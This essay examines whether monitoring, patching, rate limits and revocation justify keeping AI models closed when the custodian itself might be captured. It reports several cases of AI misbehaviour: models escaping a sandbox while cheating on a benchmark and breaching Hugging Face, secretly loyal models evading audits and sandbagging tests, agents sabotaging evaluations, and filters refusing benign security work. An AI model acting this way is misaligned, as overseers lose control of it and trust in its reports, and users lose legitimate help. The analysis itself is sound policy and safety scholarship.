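# Can monitoring and revocation justify keeping AI models closed if the custodian itself may be captured?

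## Closed and open models, and the dispute over who is the threat

Under closed custody, the organisation that built an AI model, or a few organisations, keep the core of the model and let everyone else use it only as an online service or not at all. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Under open-weight release, the developer publishes the model, and anyone may download, run and alter it. Advocates of closed custody value it because someone can monitor a dangerous model and switch it off. Critics answer that it leaves a few companies, or a government, in possession of the most powerful systems.

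### What a developer keeps or gives away

A model's weights are numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly during training to improve the model's output, and they hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs next to nothing. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model without anything further from its developer.

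Getting enough computers to run a model can still be a real obstacle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. In its launch announcement, Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic (Kimi, 2026). Few hobbyists own that much hardware, but a company can rent it.

A hosted model runs on machines that the developer controls, and its weights stay there. Users send requests over the internet and get back only the answers. A downloaded model runs on a computer the user chooses, and the developer may never learn of it.

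Access to a model can range from none for outsiders to enough for anybody to rebuild it, and Bengio and colleagues list seven levels. They use API (application programming interface) to mean a connection through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model, and fine-tuning to mean further training that adapts a model to a particular job. The examples in the table are theirs except for the last, which comes from Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), where it is classed as "open source".

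| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
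| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model anywhere | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also work with the training data and code, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

People usually call the first four levels "closed". The break after them matters more than any other in the table, because beyond it the developer no longer holds the only copies. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down a published model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a takedown does not stop anyone who has already saved a copy or finds one elsewhere.

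The three lower levels also differ from one another, but those differences matter less here. Most models that the press calls "open source" are released without the data and code that produced them, so outsiders can run and change them but cannot remake them from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that disclosed its training data as fully as the standard definition of open source requires.

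The table also sorts models by what outsiders can do, not by which outsiders can do it. A developer can give auditors full access before release, or open a model to successively larger groups, as Bengio and colleagues describe. A model can therefore be temporarily available only to selected people.

Kimi K3 went from closed to open in ten days. Moonshot launched it on 16 July as a hosted service, and developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a technical paper that examined the released files, dates the publication of the weights to 26 July. After that, Moonshot could still shut down its own K3 service but could no longer withdraw the model from everyone.

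### The custodian and the four levers

The custodian of a closed model is the organisation that holds its weights, together with the people who decide what happens to them. An outside user is anyone who reaches the model only through the custodian's service. Because every request from an outside user passes through machines the custodian controls, the custodian keeps four powers over the model after release: monitoring, patching, rate limits and revocation.

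Monitoring means inspecting what users ask and what the model answers, mostly with automatic filters. A filter might, for example, flag a request for a program to break into a neighbour's email. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes Anthropic screening queries to its closed models for signs of work on hacking or biological weapons. Moonshot ran into such filters when it compared K3 with its American rivals on an in-house test of 80 coding tasks, some of them about cybersecurity. In the results that Kimi published with the weights, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task outright and passed 13 to a fallback, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten under its cybersecurity guard. Because the tasks were part of a test and not an attack, these results also give some idea of how much ordinary work the filters catch.

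Patching means changing the model, or the filters around it, after release. Suppose a user discovers that a closed model will give forbidden instructions if the request is framed as a bedtime story. Once the custodian fixes the fault, the trick fails for everyone, and users don't have to install anything. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make people adopt it.

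Rate limits cap how much one user can do in a given time. Heavy users of free chatbots, for example, often have to wait a few hours before continuing. The same cap slows down a fraudster who wants to generate a hundred thousand personalised letters by the evening.

Revocation means ending access for one user, a group or everyone. A company might close the account of a customer it caught writing scam messages. It might also retire an old model, in which case every business that built a product on that model has to move to another.

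### Fear of the user and fear of the custodian

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer use any of the four levers on the copies people download, which alarms those who worry about outside users. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can retrain the model on harmful examples or remove the code that blocks certain uses. Bengio and colleagues concede that many users will have neither the skill nor the wish to do so, but they worry about the highly motivated few, who need only one copy. In September 2026, according to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in a report that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

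Other people worry about the custodian. If only a few organisations hold the strongest models, those organisations can use them against everyone else or decide who else may use them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, whom *Media Monitor* also cites, calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. An essay in the Journal of Democracy, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, goes further and presents open weights as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarian rule.

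Hrant Kostanyan makes a more commercial version of this argument in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), reporting that three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' use of AI through APIs. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models. The figure measures how much business customers depend on those providers and is not evidence that any of them has abused its position.

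Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to open release because the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, supporters of open weights see this same loss of control as the strength of such models, since no single company can control who uses them or how.

### The letter and the reply, July 2026

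Specialists had argued about this for years before Kimi K3 turned it into a public dispute. Its developer, Moonshot, reported that K3 slightly trailed the best closed models, scoring 67.5 on DeepSWE, a programming test, against 70.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Bengio and colleagues had estimated in February that closed models led open ones by less than a year, and by September Mozilla was citing an average lead of about four months. K3 was also Chinese, and the Trump administration was weighing action against Chinese developers, which it accused of copying American models by distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

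On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. It compares open models to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs most of the internet. The signatories argue that open weights keep the market competitive, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let hospitals, universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own.

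The signatories grant that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", that a published model is beyond its developer's control, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they say attackers will have advanced AI in any case, and defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They argue that concentrating advanced AI behind a few such models creates "a small number of single points of failure".

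Published counts of the signatories differ, mainly because the list kept growing. On the day the letter appeared, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that 25 companies had signed, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that more joined over the weekend, including Google and OpenAI. The figure of 235 comes from Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, which is dated 2 August but first appeared in a newsletter, so the count may be slightly older. On 3 August, Microsoft gave the total as more than 270 companies and organisations, which did not include Anthropic.

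Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement that Anthropic published, that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that a ban on Chinese models would miss its target, because the people likely to misuse them are not law-abiding American businesses. He asked instead for tighter control of advanced chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He said such tests should determine whether open models add to the risk, and that nobody should decide this in advance.

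In his reply, Amodei accepts much of what the letter says about access, competition and customers' control, but rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver even in the best case.

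Each side has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he denied that this was ever his aim. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Nvidia sells chips and gains from every additional model that needs them. But commercial interest does not predict every position. OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, and both signed, although OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open models shortly before.

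An incident from the same month can be read as evidence for either side. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Axios presented this as a live test of Amodei's warnings about open weights. But the models had escaped from their own developer's test environment, which seems closer to the letter's point that closed systems can fail. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so its staff used open models they could run themselves.

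Washington has so far chosen neither a ban nor the mandatory tests that Amodei wanted. In early August the White House prepared a voluntary review of advanced models and planned to exempt open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering open models from American companies and said the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Zhou (2026) reported in the newsletter *China Tech Bite* that by mid-October the government had still not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist.

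Anthropic and the signatories both see risks from the public and from the powerful. The signatories acknowledge in their letter that outsiders can misuse open models. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for conquest or repression, and he ranks misuse by outsiders second. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. That model would be completely closed. Its custodian could monitor, patch, limit and withdraw it at will, but none of this would protect anyone, because the custodian would be the threat.

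Amodei is concerned with foreign autocracies and the letter's signatories mostly with dominant suppliers, but the problem is more general. The custodian controls every safeguard that protects the public from outside users, and the wrong people might gain control of any custodian, private or public, with nobody able to stop them. If that can happen, do monitoring and revocation still justify keeping powerful models closed?

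## The argument for closed custody, premise by premise

Supporters of closed custody seldom write their argument out in full. Their papers and statements supply four of its premises, and the fifth usually goes unstated:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them.
2. A developer that only hosts its model keeps the four levers: monitoring, patching, rate limits and revocation.
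3. The levers prevent a worthwhile share of serious misuse.
4. It is easier to secure the few sites that hold a closed model than to police countless holders of an open one.
5. The custodian will use the levers for the public and not for itself.

The conclusion is that the most capable models should stay closed.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes letting anyone download small models made for teaching, putting tighter conditions on stronger ones, and reserving the strongest for vetted organisations, which could use them but not download them freely. It accepts that open weights have benefits, such as private use, independent audits and less dependence on a few suppliers. "Worthwhile" in premise 3 must therefore mean that the levers prevent enough harm to outweigh the loss of these benefits.

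### Who asserts the first four

Nobody in this dispute seems to deny that release cannot be undone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Z.ai, which publishes its own models' weights, co-wrote that framework. When the company announced GLM-5.3 in August, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were released, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

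The point is also old for this field. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) listed the inability to withdraw access among five properties that set open models apart.

Toh and Jain give the fullest version of premise 2, adding the power to investigate abuse to the four levers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI models to show what a developer loses by publishing the weights. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

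Premise 3 has less support. Toh and Jain say that their scheme would not eliminate misuse, and most of their evidence concerns how easily people can strip safeguards from open weights. In one case they cite, researchers spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. This result shows how weak an open model's safeguards can be, but not how much misuse the developer of a hosted model catches. Other researchers removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. Toh and Jain answer that the provider can detect such an attack and cut off the attacker, but that is true only if the provider monitors for such attacks.

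Anthropic has compared the two kinds of model directly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never got past those of the Claude models tested. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product against its own, and a more patient attacker might do better. Still, the difference is large enough to make premise 3 plausible for hacking.

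Toh and Jain support half of premise 4. They point out that anyone able to fine-tune a published model can make a new version of it, and that public repositories already hold millions of models, many of them variants of a fairly small number of originals. Tse and colleagues add that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people who lacked the skill to do this. Policing all these holders looks hopeless, but it doesn't follow that anyone can secure the few sites where a closed model is kept, especially against their owners.

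### The premise about the custodian

Writers on open-weight risk often touch on premise 5 without stating it. Kapoor and colleagues say that closed developers can, "in theory", reduce, restrict or block access to their models. Casper and colleagues say that "risk-conscious developers" can patch a hazardous model or pull it from distribution. Tse and colleagues think closed models can have higher risk thresholds because safeguards and restricted access offset some of the risk, but add in brackets that "this assumes effective internal governance". Each of these claims holds only if the developer chooses to act well.

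Without an assumption like this, the conclusion does not follow. A custodian's monitoring could catch every criminal customer, and its data centres could keep out every thief, while its chief executive used the unfiltered model to search the private messages of journalists investigating the company. Premises 1 to 4 would all still be true, but the public might be worse off than if the company had published the weights, because publication would at least have let the journalists use the same model to defend themselves.

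Supporters don't need to believe that custodians are saints, however. The argument would survive if the harm that closure prevents were greater than everything it costs:

M > B + p × D

M is the harm from outside users that closure prevents, and B is the value of the benefits that people lose. p is the chance that the custodian turns the model against the public, and D is the extra damage it could then do because nobody else has the model. Only extra damage counts, since a developer that publishes its weights still has its own copy and can misuse it. Premise 5 sets p at zero, which leaves M > B, or premise 3. Without premise 5, a defender of closure has to show that p × D is small, either because something binds the custodian or because its exclusive hold on the model gives it little power. Nobody has reliable figures for any of the four quantities, so the formula can't settle whether closure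 is justified.

Toh and Jain propose a partial substitute, in which an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would define the tiers and oversee who gets access to what. This would make it harder for a developer to favour its friends or shut out its critics. But the operator would still hold the weights and the controls, and the scheme mainly regulates the people who want access. Vetting them would not show the body what the operator itself does with the model. If the body could also inspect and overrule the operator, the public would have to trust that body too.

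Kapoor and colleagues discuss the custodian's power as a reason in favour of open models. They write that developers of closed models decide unilaterally what a model may and may not do, while people who hold the weights can choose differently. Anyone arguing for closure should also count this unilateral control as a drawback, even when the developer means well.

### What people can already do without the closed model

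The objection from marginal risk concerns M, the harm that closure prevents. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of an open model as the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that past studies had mostly not assessed this added risk clearly. By the same reasoning, keeping a model closed does not prevent a burglary if the burglar can get the same advice from a model that anyone can download.

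In June 2026, while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complained that attackers were gaining models close to the best just as restrictions kept defenders from using Mythos. Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to selected defenders, so the complaint is fairer for the defenders it did not select.

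Marginal risk is hard to measure because it requires a shared baseline, which researchers often struggle to establish, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. It can also mislead when developers assess it one release at a time. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can call its own contribution negligible, but Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a substantial risk.

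The objection also depends on what other developers do. It is strong when one company keeps its model closed while rivals publish theirs. It would be weaker if a rule required every capable developer, including Moonshot and Z.ai, to keep its models closed, because open models would then stop catching up. Closure would prevent more misuse under such a rule, but D would also rise, because no open model would end a custodian's advantage.

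### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers estimate the lag by finding the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Raschka (2026) uses a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking, both in short tasks and in simulated attacks on whole networks, and published its estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry uses Epoch's index for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested both general and hacking ability for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*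 (2026).

| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
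| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from how people measure the lag. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the gap grows daily until a better open model appears. Estimates also depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The public figures may understate the lag because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

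It is also unclear whether open models are steadily catching up. AISI found that the gap in hacking had shrunk from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025, but its newest results suggest that the gap has since held roughly steady. Epoch found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025. Six months is therefore a reasonable round figure for hacking and perhaps a generous one for general ability.

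### What withdrawal is worth with a six-month lag

Suppose a company launches a hosted model on 1 January, and a rival publishes an open model with the same abilities on 1 July. On 1 March the company learns that criminals are using its model to break into hospital networks, and it withdraws the model the same day. This denies them those abilities for four months. If the company had found out on 1 June, withdrawal would have denied them the abilities for one month, and from July onwards it would mostly have sent them to the open model. In general, if the open model lags the hosted one by L months and the company withdraws its model after t months, criminals lose the abilities for L − t months, or for no time once t exceeds L. With a lag of 64 days, the withdrawal on 1 March would have denied them the abilities for five days.

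The criminals can also use older open models in the meantime. They lose the difference between the withdrawn model and the best one they can still download, which is about half a year of progress. That much progress can matter a lot. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since testing began. Price is unlikely to stop anyone from switching. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices.

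A company that keeps launching stronger closed models can maintain this advantage indefinitely. People who rely on open models will then always be about six months behind, although they eventually get each ability. Closure by one company therefore delays the spread of dangerous abilities, and withdrawal can preserve only what remains of that delay.

The custodian's own head start is longer. All these estimates count from a closed model's public release, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the company in the example had finished its model in October, it would have had nine months before any outsider could run an equivalent independently. Withdrawal could have protected the public from outside users for at most six of those months.

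### Months of warning

A lead of a few months can still be useful. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar argument about AI systems that might turn against people. If the closed models are safe, a six-month lead gives them time to warn of a dangerous open model and prepare for it.

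Anthropic has tried this with hacking. It gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to everyone. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But vulnerabilities still have to be repaired once they are found, and BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's own account, securing critical infrastructure may take years. In biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years even in the best case, a five-month head start would accomplish less.

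A warning period does not require a model to stay closed for good. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its hosted service, and published the weights last. Anthropic would probably object that the wait was too short, since it found that the release significantly increased what attackers could do. A longer delay before publication would meet that objection.

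The value of the delay also depends on who can use the model during it. Anthropic chose the defenders who received Mythos Preview, and the vulnerabilities they found would also have been useful to an attacker. A custodian with hostile intentions could have used the same five months to break into the affected systems.

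## What it means for a custodian to be captured

A custodian is captured when people control it or its levers, use that control against the public it should serve, and face nobody who can effectively stop them. This applies whether the custodian was hostile from the start or came under hostile control later. An executive who reads customers' messages has abused the levers, but if the board dismisses the executive a week later, the company has not been captured.

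*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) defines a similar condition for data centres run by AI agents. An authority lists the actions it must be able to take, such as observing, restricting or terminating a program, and sets how soon each must take effect and how long the effect must last. Capture occurs when one of these actions fails and no independent path can restore it. A path is independent only if those in control cannot alter, suppress, impersonate or revoke any part of it.

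Suppose a company's safety committee can order the chief executive to stop using a model, but only an engineer who reports to the chief executive can carry out the order. The committee then has no way to enforce its order independently of the chief executive. Even an independent court can't stop someone from using the model to win an election if it rules two years afterward.

### What capture is not

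A thief who copies the weights gets the model but not the organisation. The custodian still controls its own service and can continue to monitor its customers and revoke their access. Better security would help against the thief, but a captor may already have access to the weights.

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should regulate. An AI company that persuades a ministry to weaken safety rules may have captured the ministry, but nobody has captured the company. Regulatory capture can still make the company easier to capture, because it removes one of the bodies that might have stopped a captor.

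Capture also differs from ordinary misuse. A customer who asks a hosted model for help with a fraud controls only their own requests, and the custodian can flag or limit those requests or close the account. These measures don't constrain a captor, who controls the custodian.

Finally, an AI system might seize control itself. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that companies are giving AI agents more of the work of building and checking new models. An agent with goals its developers did not intend could pass those goals on to its successors and sabotage the tests that might reveal them. In a capture, by contrast, the AI may do exactly what its operators want. Sahoo and Shenk point out that either can happen without the other. AI agents might obey one faction perfectly after the lawful authority has lost control, or a model might escape from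 a laboratory without giving any faction power.

### Four routes

Which levers a captor gets depends on how they gain control.

| Route | Levers that pass to the captor | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| A lone employee | Those within the employee's job, often only one | Nobody else, at first |
| The organisation's own leadership | All four | Staff who carry out the orders |
| Open compulsion by a government | Those the order covers, possibly all four | The company, and often the public |
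| Covert infiltration by a foreign service | Those its recruits or hacked systems control | Only the infiltrators |

An employee who works on monitoring might read a politician's conversations or exempt a friend's account from the filters. One who works on training might alter the model itself. *AI Integrity* (2026), which compares possible attackers, notes that insiders have legitimate access and know the system, but they are limited to their own access and expertise, and they risk prosecution. Colleagues who notice can also revoke their access. A lone employee is therefore unlikely to achieve capture unless they make a hidden change to the model that outlasts their access.

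Several employees together may be able to do more than anyone expects from their separate permissions. Sahoo and Shenk worked through an imaginary data centre, run by five AI agents, in which the government has lawfully stopped a dangerous program. No agent can restart it alone, but one can class the program as critical and make a spare copy, and another can restart critical programs that have a spare. Together they can bring the program back, because the order covers only the copies that existed when the government issued it. Of the 31 possible groups of one or more agents, 10 can defeat the order. The result depends on the permissions and not on who holds them, so it would also apply to five employees who held them. A company that reviews each person's access separately could miss this danger.

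The custodian's leadership already decides who reads the logs, what the next patch changes and whose account to close, so it doesn't have to break in or recruit anybody. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect that chief executives could also demand unmonitored access to the strongest models, perhaps by saying that monitoring slows their work. They are particularly concerned about helpful-only models, which lack the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Some employees already use such models for research.

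A government can order a company to hand over users' conversations, change a model's answers or cut off a customer. The company's staff still run the system, but the government decides how they use it. Governments already pressure AI companies publicly, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Public pressure at least gives the company a chance to object or go to court. If the government also forbids the company to mention the order, the company loses much of that protection.

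A foreign intelligence service works in secret, so the custodian still believes that it alone is in control. According to *AI Integrity*, a state can break into networks, recruit insiders, tamper with suppliers or deceive staff, with almost no limit on its budget. If the custodian discovers the operation, the state could face diplomatic trouble and perhaps sanctions, and a recruited employee could go to prison. The service would probably prefer to read conversations and make subtle changes to the model, since closing accounts would draw attention. If it only copies the weights and leaves, it has stolen the model but has not captured the custodian.

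### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson and colleagues describe the most extreme outcome of capture, in which one person or a small group takes over a country. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this.

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that rulers need other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out policies, and both can refuse. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes a military coup, in which officers suddenly seize power, from an executive coup, in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela. Both kinds depend on the continued cooperation of many people. AI could remove that need, and Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make a coup easier.

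The first is an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out where human soldiers would have refused. Similarly, an AI company's management might train AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, even an unethical one, and such instructions might include preparing a later coup.

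Plotters can carry out a military coup without controlling the whole army. Davidson told AXRP that they mainly have to convince the rest of the military that they have already won, for example by taking over the radio stations. He thinks a tenth of an automated army could be enough if it were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing during the confusion.

The second development is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests that is deliberately put into a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls that party the principal, which might be a state, a company executive or another powerful actor. A narrow loyalty makes the model do one particular thing in certain circumstances, while a broad loyalty makes it judge in every conversation whether and how it can help its principal.

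Davidson and colleagues describe how such a loyalty might spread. A chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors. Years later, an army buys robots that run on a descendant of these models, and its inspectors find nothing wrong because the company understands the technology much better than they do.

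Lamerton and Roger have trained narrow loyalties into small open-weight models from the Qwen-2.5 family, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues' summary of their own paper. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could study only the models' behaviour could not distinguish them from ordinary models. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. Whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty is still an open question.

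The third development is exclusive access to dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons, hacking or planning a political campaign. Davidson and colleagues expect access to become more concentrated in two ways. The number of leading projects may fall because costs are rising, a project whose AI can improve itself may pull far ahead, or a government may merge rival projects. Within each project, fewer people may have access as security rules tighten and AI systems replace researchers. Those who still have access could hide how capable their models are, since a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests.

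Someone with exclusive access could use it to bring about the other two developments. A head of state might ask a private AI adviser how to get loyal robots into the army, and an executive might use superior research models to hide a loyalty from auditors. Exclusive access is also the danger that follows most directly from closed custody, because publishing a model's weights would end exclusive access to that model. But Davidson and colleagues don't recommend publishing everything. They would keep weapons research secret, for example, but have several independent bodies oversee it.

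### How much of this depends on future AI

Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three developments would require AI much more advanced than the models of the time, surpassing the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Important institutions, such as armies and governments, would also have to adopt the AI before anyone could use loyal workforces or secret loyalties for a coup. Exclusive access does not depend on such adoption, since someone could use it to build weapons privately or to win an ordinary political struggle.

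Some of these conditions are now closer to being met, at least inside the companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Each week, AI monitors flagged about 100,000 records of AI activity, and people reviewed around 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model. A chief executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would therefore still have to get past human colleagues, but fewer of them would be doing or checking the work.

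Governments are also using AI more. According to Kwon and colleagues' summary, leading models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support the choice of targets. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that agencies should treat models as possible insider threats because of the secret information they can reach. But soldiers can still refuse an order when their army consults a model.

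Lesser forms of capture don't need any of these advances. The owner of a popular chatbot could already search opponents' conversations, close a newspaper's account or tilt the model's answers before an election. Any of these would be capture, even without a coup, if nobody could stop the owner in time.

### Lawful orders, good and bad

A company is not captured when a court orders it to close the accounts of a group that is planning a biological attack. The company loses control over part of its service, but the order protects the public and a higher court can reverse it. An honest mistake by the court about one of the accounts would not by itself make the order capture.

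Suppose parliament has given a security ministry the power to close accounts without stating a reason, and the ministry closes those of opposition newspapers a week before an election. The order is lawful, so an employee or a model that follows every lawful order will carry it out. It is still capture if no court or other body can restore the accounts before the vote. If a judge suspends the order the next morning, the ministry has attempted capture and failed.

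Sahoo and Shenk's definition would not cover this case, because they want to protect a lawful authority's control over the machines. By their standard, a company that ignored the ministry and that nobody could force to obey would be the clearer failure. Their standard makes sense when a government is trying to stop a dangerous program, but not when the government is the danger.

People will often disagree about whether an order serves the public. The political philosopher Philip Pettit's tough-luck test, described in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), can help. Every law disappoints somebody, but under a fair system those people share control over the lawmakers equally with everyone else, so they have reason to blame bad luck rather than a hostile power. The group whose accounts the court closed can appeal under rules that apply to everyone, while the newspapers cannot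 even learn why they lost theirs.

### The benevolent owner

An owner could have complete control of a powerful model, with nobody able to overrule them, yet use monitoring only to catch criminals, patch faults promptly and close accounts only for good reason. The company would not be captured, because nobody would be using it against the public. Sahoo and Shenk would still call the public's position exposed, because the arrangement works but the public has no independent path if it stops working.

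Pettit thinks something is already wrong. Isaiah Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of doors that must all be open, including those you don't wish to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can close one at will. If there is, you pass through only because the doorkeeper lets you, and Pettit calls this domination even if the doorkeeper never closes a door. His classic example is a slave with a kindly master. He also mentions employees whose boss can legally dismiss them at will, however unlikely the boss is to do it.

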